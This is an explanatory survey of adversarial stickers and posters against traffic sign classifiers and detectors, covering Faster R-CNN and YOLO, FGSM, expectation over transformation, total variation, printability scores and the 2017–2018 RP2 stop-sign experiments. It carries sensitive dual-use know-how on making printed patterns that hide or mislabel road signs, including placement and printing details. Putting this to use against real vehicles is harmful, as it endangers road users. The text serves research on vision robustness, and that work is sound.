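# Adversarial stickers and perturbations against traffic sign classifiers and detectors

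## Traffic sign classifiers, detectors and the ways to attack them

Adversarial stickers are printed patterns that make a computer misread a traffic sign. An attacker computes the pattern against an image-recognition model, prints it and sticks it to the sign, and the model classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign or fails to detect it. Similar patterns on a wall or a roadside board can make a model detect a sign where there is none. To people, these patterns tend to look like graffiti, faded paint or a strange poster. The technical term for the added pattern is a perturbation, which is a change to an object's appearance computed to make a model give a wrong output. Researchers have tested printed perturbations on traffic signs since 2017.

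Automated cars need cameras to read signs. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) reports that nearly all traffic sign recognition uses deep neural networks, and that lidar (distance measurement by laser) cannot correct a mistake in the camera image. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, come from training on labeled examples.

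### From camera image to recognized sign

The simpler of two approaches is to classify a picture that contains little besides the sign. Software or a person crops the frame to the sign and resizes the crop to the dimensions the model expects. The classifier then assigns a probability to each possible label and outputs the most probable one. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) attacked a small classifier with three convolutional layers (layers that slide small filters across the image) and a final layer that chooses among 17 American signs. They controlled the cropping of each image by hand.

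Such a classifier assigns one of 17 labels to every crop and cannot output "no sign". An attack on it can therefore only change the label, and a successful attack doesn't show whether the software in a car would have found the sign and cropped it the same way.

A detector takes the whole scene as input, draws a rectangular box around each object it finds, and gives each box a label and a score. It has to handle signs of any size in any part of the image, as well as frames with no signs. A detector can also be used to find the signs and pass the cropped images to a classifier, which identifies them.

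*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced a detector that works in two stages. Convolutional layers first turn the image into a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that describes what is where. A small region proposal network slides over this map and evaluates nine reference boxes at each position, in three sizes and three shapes. For each box, it computes a correction to the edges and an "objectness" score, which estimates whether the box holds an object of any kind. An image of 1000 by 600 pixels has about 20,000 reference boxes. Removing near-duplicates leaves about 2,000, and in normal use the best 300 go on to the second stage, which labels each region or rejects it as background. The detector can therefore miss a sign because the first stage didn't propose its region or because the second stage gave the region the wrong label.

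The YOLO detector, which Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) introduced in *You Only Look Once*, has no proposal stage. It divides the image into a square grid, and the cell containing an object's center is responsible for detecting that object. Each cell predicts a few boxes, each with a position, size and confidence, and the probability of each possible label. A single pass through one network produces all these predictions, which makes YOLO fast. Redmon and colleagues measured 45 frames per second, while Ren and colleagues reported 5 for Faster R-CNN with its larger network. The original grid had 7 by 7 cells with two boxes each, or 98 boxes in all. YOLO v2, the version used in several early sign attacks, has 19 by 19 cells with five boxes each, or 1,805. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still calls Faster R-CNN a leading choice where accuracy matters,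 and lists autonomous driving among its uses.

Both designs produce far more boxes than there are objects, so the extra boxes have to be removed afterwards. This step uses intersection over union, which measures how well two boxes match by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. The score ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. If two boxes are the same size and one is shifted sideways by half its width, the score is one third.

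A confidence threshold is the score below which the detector discards a box. In YOLO, the score is the box confidence multiplied by the probability of the label, and the box confidence is trained to match the intersection over union between the predicted box and the true one. The threshold is adjustable. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) used 0.1 for YOLO v2 and give its default as 0.25. If an attack lowers a sign's score to 0.2, YOLO v2 still detects the sign at the first threshold but misses it at the second. They report a default of 0.8 for the Faster R-CNN code they ran, but the two detectors compute their scores differently, so their thresholds are not directly comparable.

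Non-maximum suppression removes duplicate detections. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box whose intersection over union with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. (Faster R-CNN runs it on the proposals with a limit of 0.7.) This makes a sign harder to hide. If an attacker lowers only the best box's score, the second-best box, which suppression would have deleted, may survive in its place, so the attacker has to keep down the score of every box that could detect the sign.

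Much of this literature concerns the stop sign because the ready-made detectors in the early experiments were trained on COCO, a general collection of photographs with 80 kinds of labeled object. Pavlitska and colleagues point out that the stop sign is the only traffic sign among them. Results against such a detector may not carry over to a model that has to tell a speed limit of 40 from a limit of 100.

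### How to compute a perturbation

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could change an image so slightly that a person hardly notices, and make a network misclassify it. They managed this for every image they tried, on every network they studied, and they named the altered images adversarial examples. Write $x$ for the image as a list of $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, $f$ for the classifier, $l$ for the wrong label that the attacker wants, and $r$ for the change. The task is then to

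$$\text{minimize } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m .$$

In words: find the smallest change that produces the chosen label and still leaves a valid image. Solving this exactly is hard, so attackers turn the strict condition on the label into a penalty. Eykholt and colleagues started their 2017 work on signs from this version, where $\delta$ is the change and $y^*$ the chosen label:

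$$\min_{\delta}\; \lambda\|\delta\|_p + J\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y^*\big).$$

The first term is the size of the change. The second, $J$, is the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For a classifier, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and 0.01 gives about 4.6. The constant $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between keeping the change small and fooling the model. An attacker who would accept any wrong answer raises the loss of the true label instead.

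The gradient shows which way to change the pixels. Training computes how the loss responds to each weight and then adjusts the weights. An attacker holds the weights fixed ($\theta$ in the formula), uses the same procedure to compute how the loss responds to each pixel, and adjusts the pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced this to a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

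$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method shifts every pixel value by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss for the true label $y$. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that such small shifts are enough because networks behave locally much like a weighted sum. If a sum has $n$ inputs whose weights have average size $m$, shifting each input by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction changes the total by $\epsilon m n$. A color crop of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. With weights of average size 0.1 and a shift of 0.01 per input, too small to see, the total changes by about 3.

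Random changes of the same size as computed ones mostly cancel out. In a test by Szegedy and colleagues, a classifier still got 51% of handwritten digits right under random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, but it got none right under computed changes roughly a sixteenth as strong. Dirt on a sign is closer to random noise than to a computed change.

Most later attacks take many small steps and clip the result back into the permitted range after each one. This method is called projected gradient descent, and *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) treats it as the practical choice among gradient attacks. The same method applies to detectors, but the loss has to cover many boxes at once, each with its own confidence and label probabilities.

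### What an attacker with a printer can change

The formulas above assume that the attacker can edit the model's input directly. An attacker at the roadside can change only the face of the sign, which the camera captures differently in every frame as the car approaches. The sign may cover only a few dozen pixels at a distance and appear at a slant up close. A digital perturbation also usually covers the whole image, including background such as sky and trees, which the roadside attacker can neither control nor predict. Very faint changes may not register on the camera's sensor, and printers shift some colors and cannot reproduce others.

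In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed digitally altered photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone held roughly straight on, and fed the crops to a general image classifier. When one-step changes altered pixels by up to 16 of the 255 brightness levels, the classifier got 36% of the photographed prints right, compared with 80% of the unaltered prints. The experimenters did not deliberately vary the phone's distance or angle.

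Some perturbations survive printing, but only narrowly. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports a test on six images in which printing wiped out the purely digital perturbations, and the model classified the photographs correctly. The attacks worked again, in many cases reducing accuracy to zero, once the optimization computed its loss from the model's predictions on photographs of the prints. Attacks on traffic signs also account for physical conditions during optimization. They optimize one pattern for its average effect over many random views (expectation over transformation, or EOT) and penalize colors that a printer cannot reproduce (the non-printability score, or NPS). Unlike the perturbations in the 2024 paper, those on signs are visible, and Eykholt and colleagues shaped theirs to pass for graffiti.

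In a poster attack, a print the size of the sign covers all of it, so the attacker can optimize over a larger area than with stickers, and the changes are often faint. In a sticker attack, printed pieces cover only part of a real sign, for example as two bars above and below the word STOP, and they need strong contrast because the area is small. Stickers are closer to what a vandal would do, and they leave most of the original sign visible to the camera.

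### What the attacker wants and knows

An attacker may want the model to mislabel a sign, miss it, or report one that is not there. Mislabeling attacks work against both classifiers and detectors. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs the wrong label the attacker chose, such as "Speed Limit 45" for a stop sign. An untargeted attack is easier because any wrong label counts. A hiding attack, which some papers call a disappearance attack, makes a detector miss a real sign, so a car acting on the output could drive through a stop sign. An appearing attack, or creation attack, makes a model report a nonexistent sign, which could cause the car to brake unnecessarily.

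Researchers measure all of these attacks by the attack success rate, the share of test images or video frames in which the attack has its intended effect. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing which images were counted. In their 2017 tests, for instance, Eykholt and colleagues counted an image only if the model classified the clean sign correctly from the same distance and angle, so that they did not attribute the model's existing errors to the sticker.

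Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and can compute gradients directly, while a black-box attacker does not know the weights. Eykholt and colleagues gave two reasons for studying the white-box case: an attacker could approximate a car's model by reverse engineering, and anyone who designs a defense should know what the strongest opponent can do. The second reason holds even if real attackers never obtain a car's model. The first is a conjecture, since the paper's experiments attack sign classifiers that the group trained itself. A white-box success rate is also weak evidence of how well an attacker would do without the weights.

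An attacker without the model's weights can query the model. Yan and Yin separate attacks that use the model's scores from those that use only its final decision. The attacker can also compute a pattern against a different model and rely on it transferring to the target. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer on images of digits. When they computed images that one model always misclassified, another model misclassified between 2% and 87% of them, depending on the pair of models.

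An attacker can improve the odds of success by training a substitute on the target model's outputs and attacking the substitute. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) reports this attack on a classifier for 43 German signs. The substitute did not have to match the target closely. Two substitutes that started from 1,000 images reached only 71% accuracy, and a less accurate one that started from 500 produced perturbations that transferred as well or better. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) used the same method with 800 queries per target and reports misclassification rates of 96% on an Amazon classification service and 89% on a Google one. In both papers, the altered inputs went directly to the model, whereas a printed pattern has to work both through a camera and on a different model.

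## How a printed pattern is made to survive distance, angle and printing

### How many pixels a pattern covers

The farther a sign is from the camera, the fewer pixels it covers, and the fine parts of a pattern disappear first. For a sign that faces the camera, the width in pixels is

$$w_{\text{px}} = \frac{f\,W}{d},$$

where $W$ is the real width, $d$ the distance and $f$ the focal length in pixels, a number that combines the lens and the sensor. On an image 1,280 pixels wide, a focal length of 1,000 pixels corresponds to a field of view of about 65 degrees.

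The stop sign that Eykholt and colleagues used in 2017 measured 76 cm. They photographed it from 5 to 40 ft, and started their drive-by videos about 250 ft away. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the sign and a 2 cm stripe on it have these widths:

| Distance | Stop sign (76 cm) | Stripe (2 cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ft (1.5 m) | 500 pixels | 13 pixels |
| 40 ft (12.2 m) | 62 pixels | 1.6 pixels |
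| 250 ft (76 m) | 10 pixels | 0.26 pixels |

At 250 ft, one pixel covers almost four stripes. The camera records their average, so alternating black and white stripes turn gray. At 40 ft the stripes are still visible, but many pixels straddle a border, which lowers the contrast. A slanted view makes this worse because a stripe's apparent width shrinks with the cosine of the angle. At 60 degrees the width halves, leaving a stripe at 40 ft only 0.8 pixels wide.

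Moving the camera closer doesn't always make fine details of the pattern easier to resolve. If a classifier resizes its crops to 32 by 32 pixels, a 2 cm stripe on a 76 cm sign is 0.84 pixels wide even when the camera is 5 ft away.

In their 2018 work on detectors, Eykholt and colleagues found that from far away, at sharp angles or in poor light, the camera captured only the sign's shape, general color and lettering, and the attack failed. They suggested that an attacker would have to change those large features, for instance by attaching pieces to the edge of the sign to change its outline. A simpler precaution is to keep fine detail out of the pattern. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, did this for decals on vehicle roofs, which a drone sees from above. Their decal was 2 m wide and had 256 cells per side,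 while one camera pixel covered 5.6 cm of the roof, or about seven cells. They blurred the decal by a matching amount at every step of the optimization so that the attack could not depend on detail the camera would lose.

### Optimizing over many views

A perturbation computed for a single image often stops working once the image rotates or shifts a little. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation to deal with this. Their objective is

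$$\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y^*\mid t(x')\big)-\lambda\,\big\|\mathrm{LAB}(t(x'))-\mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\big\|_2\Big].$$

Here $x$ is the original surface as a flat image, $x'$ is the altered surface and $y^*$ is the label the attacker wants. One random view is $t$, and $T$ is the range of views, which the attacker has to choose. The first term rewards a high probability for the wrong label. The second penalizes visible change, measured in LAB, a color space in which equal distances look roughly equal to people. Both terms are averages over views, so they depend on the pattern as the camera captures it.

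One step of the optimization goes like this. The program samples a batch of views, say 40, each with its own distance, angle, position, brightness and noise. It renders the current pattern in each of them. With a simple renderer, every pixel of the view is a weighted sum of pattern pixels plus some background, which makes the whole view $Mx'+b$ for some matrix $M$ and background $b$. The classifier then processes the 40 rendered images, and the program averages the 40 losses. Finally, it computes the gradient of this average, working backwards through the classifier and through $M$, and takes one step of projected gradient descent. The next step uses new views. (New views of 3D objects are expensive to compute, so Athalye and colleagues reused up to 80% of each batch of 40.)

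Distant views lead to coarse patterns because of the averaging in the matrix $M$. If one camera pixel averages 50 pattern pixels with equal weights, all 50 get the same small correction from that view, and only a change in their average can affect that camera pixel.

Averaging the logarithm of the probability also favors patterns that work moderately well in every view over patterns that fail badly in one. Suppose one pattern gives the wrong label a probability of 0.99 in two views and 0.01 in a third, while another gives it 0.5 in all three. The first has the higher average probability, 0.66, but its average loss is 1.54 against 0.69 for the second, so the optimization moves toward the second.

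Athalye and colleagues tested the method on Inception-v3, a general image classifier. They picked a random wrong label as the target for each of 1,000 photographs, then evaluated each altered photograph in 1,000 random views. On average, the classifier gave the target label in 96.4% of the views and the correct label in 0.9%, compared with 70% correct for the unaltered photographs. They then computed surface colors for ten 3D models, with 20 target labels each. The classifier gave the target label in an average of 83.4% of 100 simulated views per object, but the rate was much lower for some of the 200 objects.

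They also 3D-printed two of the objects, a turtle and a baseball, in color and took 100 photographs of each while walking around it. The classifier labeled the turtle "rifle" in 82% of the photographs, gave another wrong label in 16% and was right in 2%. It labeled the baseball "espresso" in 59%, gave another wrong label in 31% and was right in 10%. It labeled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

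This was strong evidence that printed patterns can work from many angles, but weaker evidence that they can work across a wide range of distances. For the printed objects, the simulated camera distance varied only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, a factor of 1.2, whereas a car approaching a sign from 40 ft to 5 ft covers a factor of 8. Athalye and colleagues point out that the method isn't guaranteed to work outside the range of views the attacker chose. Widening that range generally requires a larger perturbation. In their experiments, the average change per pixel was about 100 times larger for the 3D objects, which had to work in any orientation, than for the flat photographs, which were rotated by at most 22.5 degrees.

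### Simulated views and real photographs

Athalye and colleagues simulated all the views they used for optimization. In 2017, Eykholt and colleagues instead photographed real signs from different distances and angles and in different light, then added random crops, brightness changes and geometric distortions by computer. An alignment function rotated and scaled the pattern to fit the sign in each photograph. They argued that synthetic views alone can miss subtle physical effects. That is plausible, since real photographs contain shadows, sensor noise and the camera's color processing, which a simple renderer lacks unless someone adds them. But they did not compare their sticker on the road with one computed only from simulated views, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

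These photographs also lack information about how the ink will look or how a glossy sticker will reflect the sun, because they show a clean sign to which the program adds the pattern digitally. Photographing the printed pattern and optimizing again would supply this information, as in the 2024 test on six images described earlier, but every round then needs a new print.

Athalye and colleagues objected to using photographs because each pattern would require taking and preparing many of them, and because there is no simple way to map a pattern onto photographs of a complex 3D object. The second objection hardly applies to traffic signs, which are flat, but the first became more serious when the target changed from classifiers to detectors. In their initial experiments with a detector, Eykholt and colleagues found that a pattern failed if the sign moved away from its original position in the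 image. Aligning the pattern with real photographs of rotated signs had become too complicated, so they simulated position and rotation, placing the sign at random in each round of the optimization. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) also simulated views to attack a detector, by moving, rotating and scaling an image of the sign at random and pasting it onto background photographs.

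An attack that succeeds in simulation can fail in a physical test, but a small test may not show whether the simulation was wrong. Shrestha and colleagues printed their decals at reduced size, stuck them on die-cast model cars and photographed them from proportionally closer. This preserves the number of pixels each decal covers, which depends only on the ratio of its width to its distance. None of the printed decals worked, but with so few trials the true success rate could still have been as high as 13.3%, above the 12.1% predicted in simulation.

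### Smooth patterns

Eykholt and colleagues' 2017 method penalized the overall size of the change. In their 2018 work they found that this penalty produced very pixelated patterns, which lost their effect as the camera moved away. They replaced it with total variation, the sum of the differences between neighboring pixels:

$$TV(\delta)=\sum_{i,j}\big|\delta_{i+1,j}-\delta_{i,j}\big|+\big|\delta_{i,j+1}-\delta_{i,j}\big|.$$

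In a row of six pixels, the patterns 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 both change three pixels by 1, so a penalty on the size of the change is the same for both. Their total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighboring pixels, is 5 for the first and 1 for the second. At twice the distance, where each camera pixel averages two pattern pixels, the first pattern becomes 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, a uniform gray. The second becomes 0, 0.5, 1 and keeps a dark end and a light end. According to Eykholt and colleagues, the smoother patterns increased the effective range of the attack.

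Total variation does not limit how bold a pattern is. A solid black rectangle adds to the penalty only along its edges.

### Colors that a printer can reproduce

Printing and recapturing an image can introduce errors larger than the perturbation itself. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames to fool face recognition models. Their digital attack, when allowed to alter a whole face, changed each pixel by 1.7 on average, while printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel.

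Sharif and colleagues introduced the non-printability score to steer the optimization away from colors outside the printer's range. If $P$ is a set of printable colors, the score of a color $\hat p$ is

$$NPS(\hat p)=\prod_{p\in P}|\hat p-p|,$$

and the score of a pattern is the sum over its pixels. Eykholt and colleagues sum over the distinct colors instead. If $\hat p$ is one of the printable colors, one factor is zero and so is the product.

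If a printer can produce only three shades of gray, with brightness 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a requested brightness of 0.5 scores 0. A request for 1.0 scores 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045, and a request for 0.7 scores 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024. The request for 0.7 gets the lower score even though it is twice as far from the nearest printable shade, which is the wrong order if the aim is to stay near a printable shade. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) gives a later version that avoids this by summing, over all pixels, the squared distance to the nearest printable color. With this version, a request for 0.7 scores 0.04 and a request for 1.0 scores 0.01.

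To find the printable colors, Sharif and colleagues printed and photographed a palette containing a fifth of all digital colors, evenly spaced. The photograph contained more than 10,000 distinct colors, too many to compute with, so they reduced the set to 30 representative ones.

A printer also shifts the colors it can reproduce. Sharif and colleagues recorded which color came out for each color they requested, and used this map in reverse. If a requested brightness of 0.6 prints as 0.5, an attacker who wants 0.5 requests 0.6. Such a map only works if the printer makes the same error each time. Athalye and colleagues found that color accuracy varied between their 3D prints, so they treated the error as one more random transformation. For each simulated view, they multiplied the red, green and blue values by separate factors between 0.7 and 1.3, then shifted each by up to 0.15. They expected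 that a more exact model of the printer would have allowed a fainter pattern.

Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 evenly spaced colors to measure how far off a common assumption about printable colors can be. The median difference between the requested and printed colors was 14.4 on the CIEDE2000 scale, where a difference of about 1 is barely noticeable. The printed colors were also 46% less vivid on average.

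*Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) tested printed patches meant to cause a false "stop sign" detection, but they never raised the confidence above 0.5. The paper attributes this failure to the non-printability score, which limits the colors a patch can use. This is plausible, since fewer colors could make an attack weaker, but the low confidence alone doesn't show that the color limit was the cause, because distance, light and blur may lower it too.

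Shrestha and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, though in simulation and on vehicles rather than signs. They optimized two decals with identical settings except for the available colors, using the evenly spaced set for one and the colors they had measured for the other. They calculated a net success rate, which is how often a model missed a vehicle it had found in the clean image, minus the rate for an unoptimized decal of the same size. Over three runs each, the decal with printable colors was stronger on three of six segmentation models (models that label every pixel of an image) and weaker on two of four detectors. When they matched palettes for the number, lightness and vividness of the colors and varied only the hues, the net success rate ranged from 3.5% to 13.6%. So the particular colors a printer offers can matter more than how many there are or how vivid they are. The comparison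 is weaker evidence about traffic sign detectors, since neither decal had a net success rate above 2.6% on any detector.

### Visible strength

All these requirements go into a single objective. In the 2018 version by Eykholt and colleagues, it is

$$\min_{\delta}\;\lambda\,TV(M_x\cdot\delta)+NPS+\mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\,J\big(x_i+T_i(M_x\cdot\delta),\,y^*\big),$$

where the mask $M_x$ confines the pattern to the sticker area, $X^V$ is the collection of views and $T_i$ fits the pattern to view $x_i$. The loss $J$ is now the highest probability of the label $y^*$, here "stop sign", in any box, so minimizing it hides the sign. Each added requirement rules out some patterns that would have fooled the model as digital files. What remains is usually easier for people to see.

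Chen and colleagues controlled this tradeoff with one constant, the weight on the difference between the altered sign and a real one. A smaller weight gave a more conspicuous pattern that was more robust in front of a camera. To make the pattern robust enough, they needed a weight so small that people had trouble recognizing the result as a stop sign. They therefore let the optimization change only the red area, which allowed larger changes there while keeping the white word STOP legible.

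## The 2017–2018 stop-sign posters and stickers against classifiers

In 2017, researchers at four American universities stuck black and white rectangles on a stop sign, and a classifier labeled it "Speed Limit 45" in photographs from all 15 positions they used. They computed the rectangles with a method called Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017) first described the method. The group revised the paper for CVPR 2018, a computer vision conference, and retitled it *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. Both versions report the same main results, but the first has more detail on how the group made the signs, and the second adds a test with less careful cropping.

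### The two classifiers

The group knew of no public classifier for American signs, so they trained their own, LISA-CNN. Their images came from LISA, a collection of 47 kinds of American traffic signs. They kept the 17 most common kinds and used at most 500 images of each, 4,597 in all. Some kinds had few images, with 141 for Speed Limit 45 and 92 for Right Turn. The group resized all the images, which ranged from 6 by 6 to 167 by 168 pixels, to 32 by 32. Without any attack, LISA-CNN classified 91% of the test images correctly.

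The second classifier, GTSRB-CNN, used a public implementation of a much larger network and the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). Because the group had no German stop sign to put stickers on, they replaced the German stop signs in the training and test data with American ones from LISA. GTSRB-CNN reached 95.7% accuracy on the test images and 99.4% on 181 stop sign photographs that the group took.

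That swap makes GTSRB-CNN an odd target, because its stop-sign images come from different cameras and a different country than all its other images. A network could use such differences as a shortcut for recognizing stop signs, but it is unknown whether this one did.

### The RP2 objective

RP2 searches for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\operatorname*{arg\,min}_{\delta}\;\lambda\,\|M_x\cdot\delta\|_p+NPS+\mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\,J\big(f_\theta(x_i+T_i(M_x\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big).$$

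The attack's objective is the sum of the size of the change, the non-printability score and the loss for the attacker's label, with the loss averaged, as in EOT, over a collection $X^V$ of photographs and simulated views.

The mask $M_x$ is a grid with the same dimensions as the classifier's input. It has a 1 wherever the attacker may change the sign and a 0 everywhere else, so multiplying the perturbation by it removes any change outside the chosen area.

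The alignment function $T_i$ fits the pattern to the sign in each photograph, for instance by narrowing it when the sign is seen from the side. Without this step, the optimization would produce a pattern fixed to the picture rather than to the sign.

### Posters, letters and rectangles

The group made the posters from 34 photographs of a sign, none of which were in the classifier's training or test data. They cropped the photographs, ran RP2 with a mask covering the whole octagon, and enlarged the resulting pattern to 30 by 30 inches. Then they printed the altered sign, cut it to shape and laid it over a real one. A news item from UC San Diego compared the result to natural weathering.

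They also made a poster of a Right Turn sign, a diamond-shaped warning sign with an arrow, and chose "Stop" as the target label. The mask covered only the arrow, and they raised $\lambda$ to keep the change faint, so the arrow looks faded.

A full-size poster might still catch the eye of a careful observer, so the group next confined the changes to shapes that vandals actually leave on signs. Their first stickers spelled LOVE and HATE on the stop sign. These worked less well than the poster, and the group suspected that the letters covered parts of the sign that had little influence on the classifier. They found better places in two steps:

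1. They ran RP2 with a mask over the whole sign and $p=1$, which measures the change by the sum of its absolute values (the L1 norm). The changes gathered in a few small regions.
2. They placed rectangular masks over those regions and ran RP2 again with $p=2$, which measures the change by the square root of the sum of its squares (the L2 norm).

A small example shows why the first step concentrates the changes. Suppose the attack has to raise a score by 1, and each unit of change raises the score by 2 at one pixel and by 1 at another. The attacker could change the first pixel by 0.5, or change the first by 0.4 and the second by 0.2. The L1 norms of these changes are 0.5 and 0.6, so minimizing L1 leaves the second pixel unchanged. The L2 norms are 0.5 and about 0.45, so minimizing L2 spreads the change over both pixels.

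The second step produced solid black and solid white inside the rectangles. Evtimov and colleagues think this is because such small areas needed large changes in pixel values, either down to black or up to white. They chose rectangles so that the stickers would pass for abstract art.

To attach the stickers, they printed the sign at full size, cut out the altered regions and used the rest of the sheet as a stencil. White printed on ordinary paper looked too dark in photographs, so they switched to photo paper. Resizing photographs taken from far away or from the side blended the stickers with their surroundings, so they manually made the stickers larger than RP2 had computed.

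Evtimov and colleagues credit these adjustments for the success rates they report. The rectangles also benefited from being enlarged, so their gain over the letters cannot be attributed to the two-step search alone. The attack was also not fully automatic, because someone had to look at the photographs and correct the stickers.

### The stationary test

The group photographed each sign from 15 positions: five angles from 0 to 60 degrees at 5 ft, three angles up to 30 degrees at 10 ft, two angles at 15 and 20 ft, and straight on at 25, 30 and 40 ft. They defined the attack success rate as

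$$\frac{\sum_{c\in C}\mathbb{1}\{f_\theta(\mathcal{A}(c^{d,g}))=y^*\;\wedge\;f_\theta(c^{d,g})=y\}}{\sum_{c\in C}\mathbb{1}\{f_\theta(c^{d,g})=y\}},$$

where $c^{d,g}$ is a photograph of the clean sign from distance $d$ and angle $g$, and $\mathcal{A}(c^{d,g})$ is one of the altered sign from the same position. The denominator counts the photographs in which the classifier gives the clean sign its correct label $y$. The numerator counts how many of these have an altered counterpart with the target label $y^*$. If a classifier got 12 of 15 clean photographs right and gave the target label in nine of the 12 altered counterparts, the rate would be 75%, whatever happened in the other three. With LISA-CNN this exclusion made no difference, because it classified the clean signs correctly from every position.

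The target label for the stop sign was Speed Limit 45 on LISA-CNN and Speed Limit 80 on GTSRB-CNN, and for the Right Turn sign it was Stop. The table gives the number of positions from which the attack produced the target label.

| Distance | Positions | Stop poster, LISA-CNN | Letters, LISA-CNN | Rectangles, LISA-CNN | Rectangles, GTSRB-CNN | Right Turn poster, LISA-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
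| 5 ft | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 ft | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 and 20 ft | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 25 to 40 ft | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| All | 15 | 15 (100%) | 10 (66.67%) | 15 (100%) | 12 (80%) | 11 (73.33%) |

The letters failed at five of the 15 positions, four at 5 ft (0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees) and one at 10 ft (30 degrees). They worked from all seven positions farther away. The overall success rate of 66.67% therefore understates how effective the attack is, because eight of the 15 positions are within 10 ft of the sign. A car at 20 mph covers 10 ft in about a third of a second, so any decision to brake has to come before the car is that close.

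The letters covered the same parts of the sign at every distance, so the explanation that they covered the wrong parts doesn't explain this pattern. The rectangles were also weaker up close. LISA-CNN's average confidence in "Speed Limit 45" was 0.47 at 5 ft and 0.72 from 15 ft outward. At 5 ft and 45 degrees, it favored "Speed Limit 45" over "Stop" by only 0.37 to 0.31.

Attacks can also succeed less often at greater distances. *The Outline of Deception* found this in a 2025 test on GTSRB-CNN with patches along the edge of the sign, and suggests that it was partly because the patches were small prints on A4 paper. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues report a similar result for a coffee mug with stickers in the *Supplemental material* to their paper. A general image classifier labeled the mug "cash machine" in 10 of 14 photographs, and the four in which the attack failed were all taken from 24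 inches or more.

On GTSRB-CNN, the rectangles failed only from the side, and not consistently. At 15 degrees, the classifier labeled the sign "Speed Limit 80" from 5 and 20 ft, with confidences of 0.94 and 0.97, but "Stop" from 10 and 15 ft, with confidences of 0.75 and 0.90. Because there was only one photograph per position, the failures could be due to distance or to something else about those two images, such as the light, which the group did not control.

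The Right Turn poster mostly made the classifier unsure. The classifier's confidence in "Stop" never exceeded 0.52, whereas its average confidence in the target label on the stop sign poster was 0.81. At 5 ft and 30 degrees, "Stop" and "Yield" tied at 0.13 after rounding; an even spread over the 17 labels would give each 0.06. The classifier still mislabeled the Right Turn poster from all 15 positions. According to the first version's summary, it labeled this sign "Stop" or "Added Lane" in every test, and UC San Diego repeated the claim, but the detailed results include one "Yield".

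Both perfect scores are based on 15 photographs of a single sign. Even if the photographs were a random sample of views, 15 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%. The group compared the altered signs with clean ones, not with signs carrying arbitrary stickers of the same size. The attack is unlikely to have hit one chosen label out of 17 every time by chance. But where any wrong label counts as a success, arbitrary stickers might also have caused some of the errors.

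### The drive-by test

For the drive-by test, the group mounted a smartphone in a car and drove toward the sign on a straight track in a mostly empty parking lot, while a team member held the sign in place. They drove at up to 20 mph and recorded from about 250 ft away until the car had passed the sign. They took every tenth frame from two such videos per sign, cropped it to the sign and classified it. Taking every fifteenth frame made no significant difference.

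LISA-CNN classified the clean stop sign correctly in every sampled frame. It assigned the target label to the poster in 100% of the frames and to the rectangles in 84.8%. GTSRB-CNN assigned the target label to its rectangles in 87.5% of the frames. The group did not report a drive-by test of the letters or the Right Turn poster.

The failures with the rectangles came within about 5 ft of the sign, where both classifiers labeled it "Stop". Evtimov and colleagues argue that this hardly weakens the attack, because a car that close can no longer react. They had also optimized the stickers for greater distances and expected that adding closer photographs would fix the problem. Both points are reasonable, and they suggest that the attack worked at almost all distances where a car could still react.

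The exact percentages are less informative, because a different driver could have produced a different rate with the same stickers. At a steady speed, the last 5 ft of a 250 ft approach would supply about 2% of the frames, yet the attack failed in about 15% of the frames with the rectangular stickers used against LISA-CNN. The car probably slowed down or stopped near the sign, or the sample contained few distant frames.

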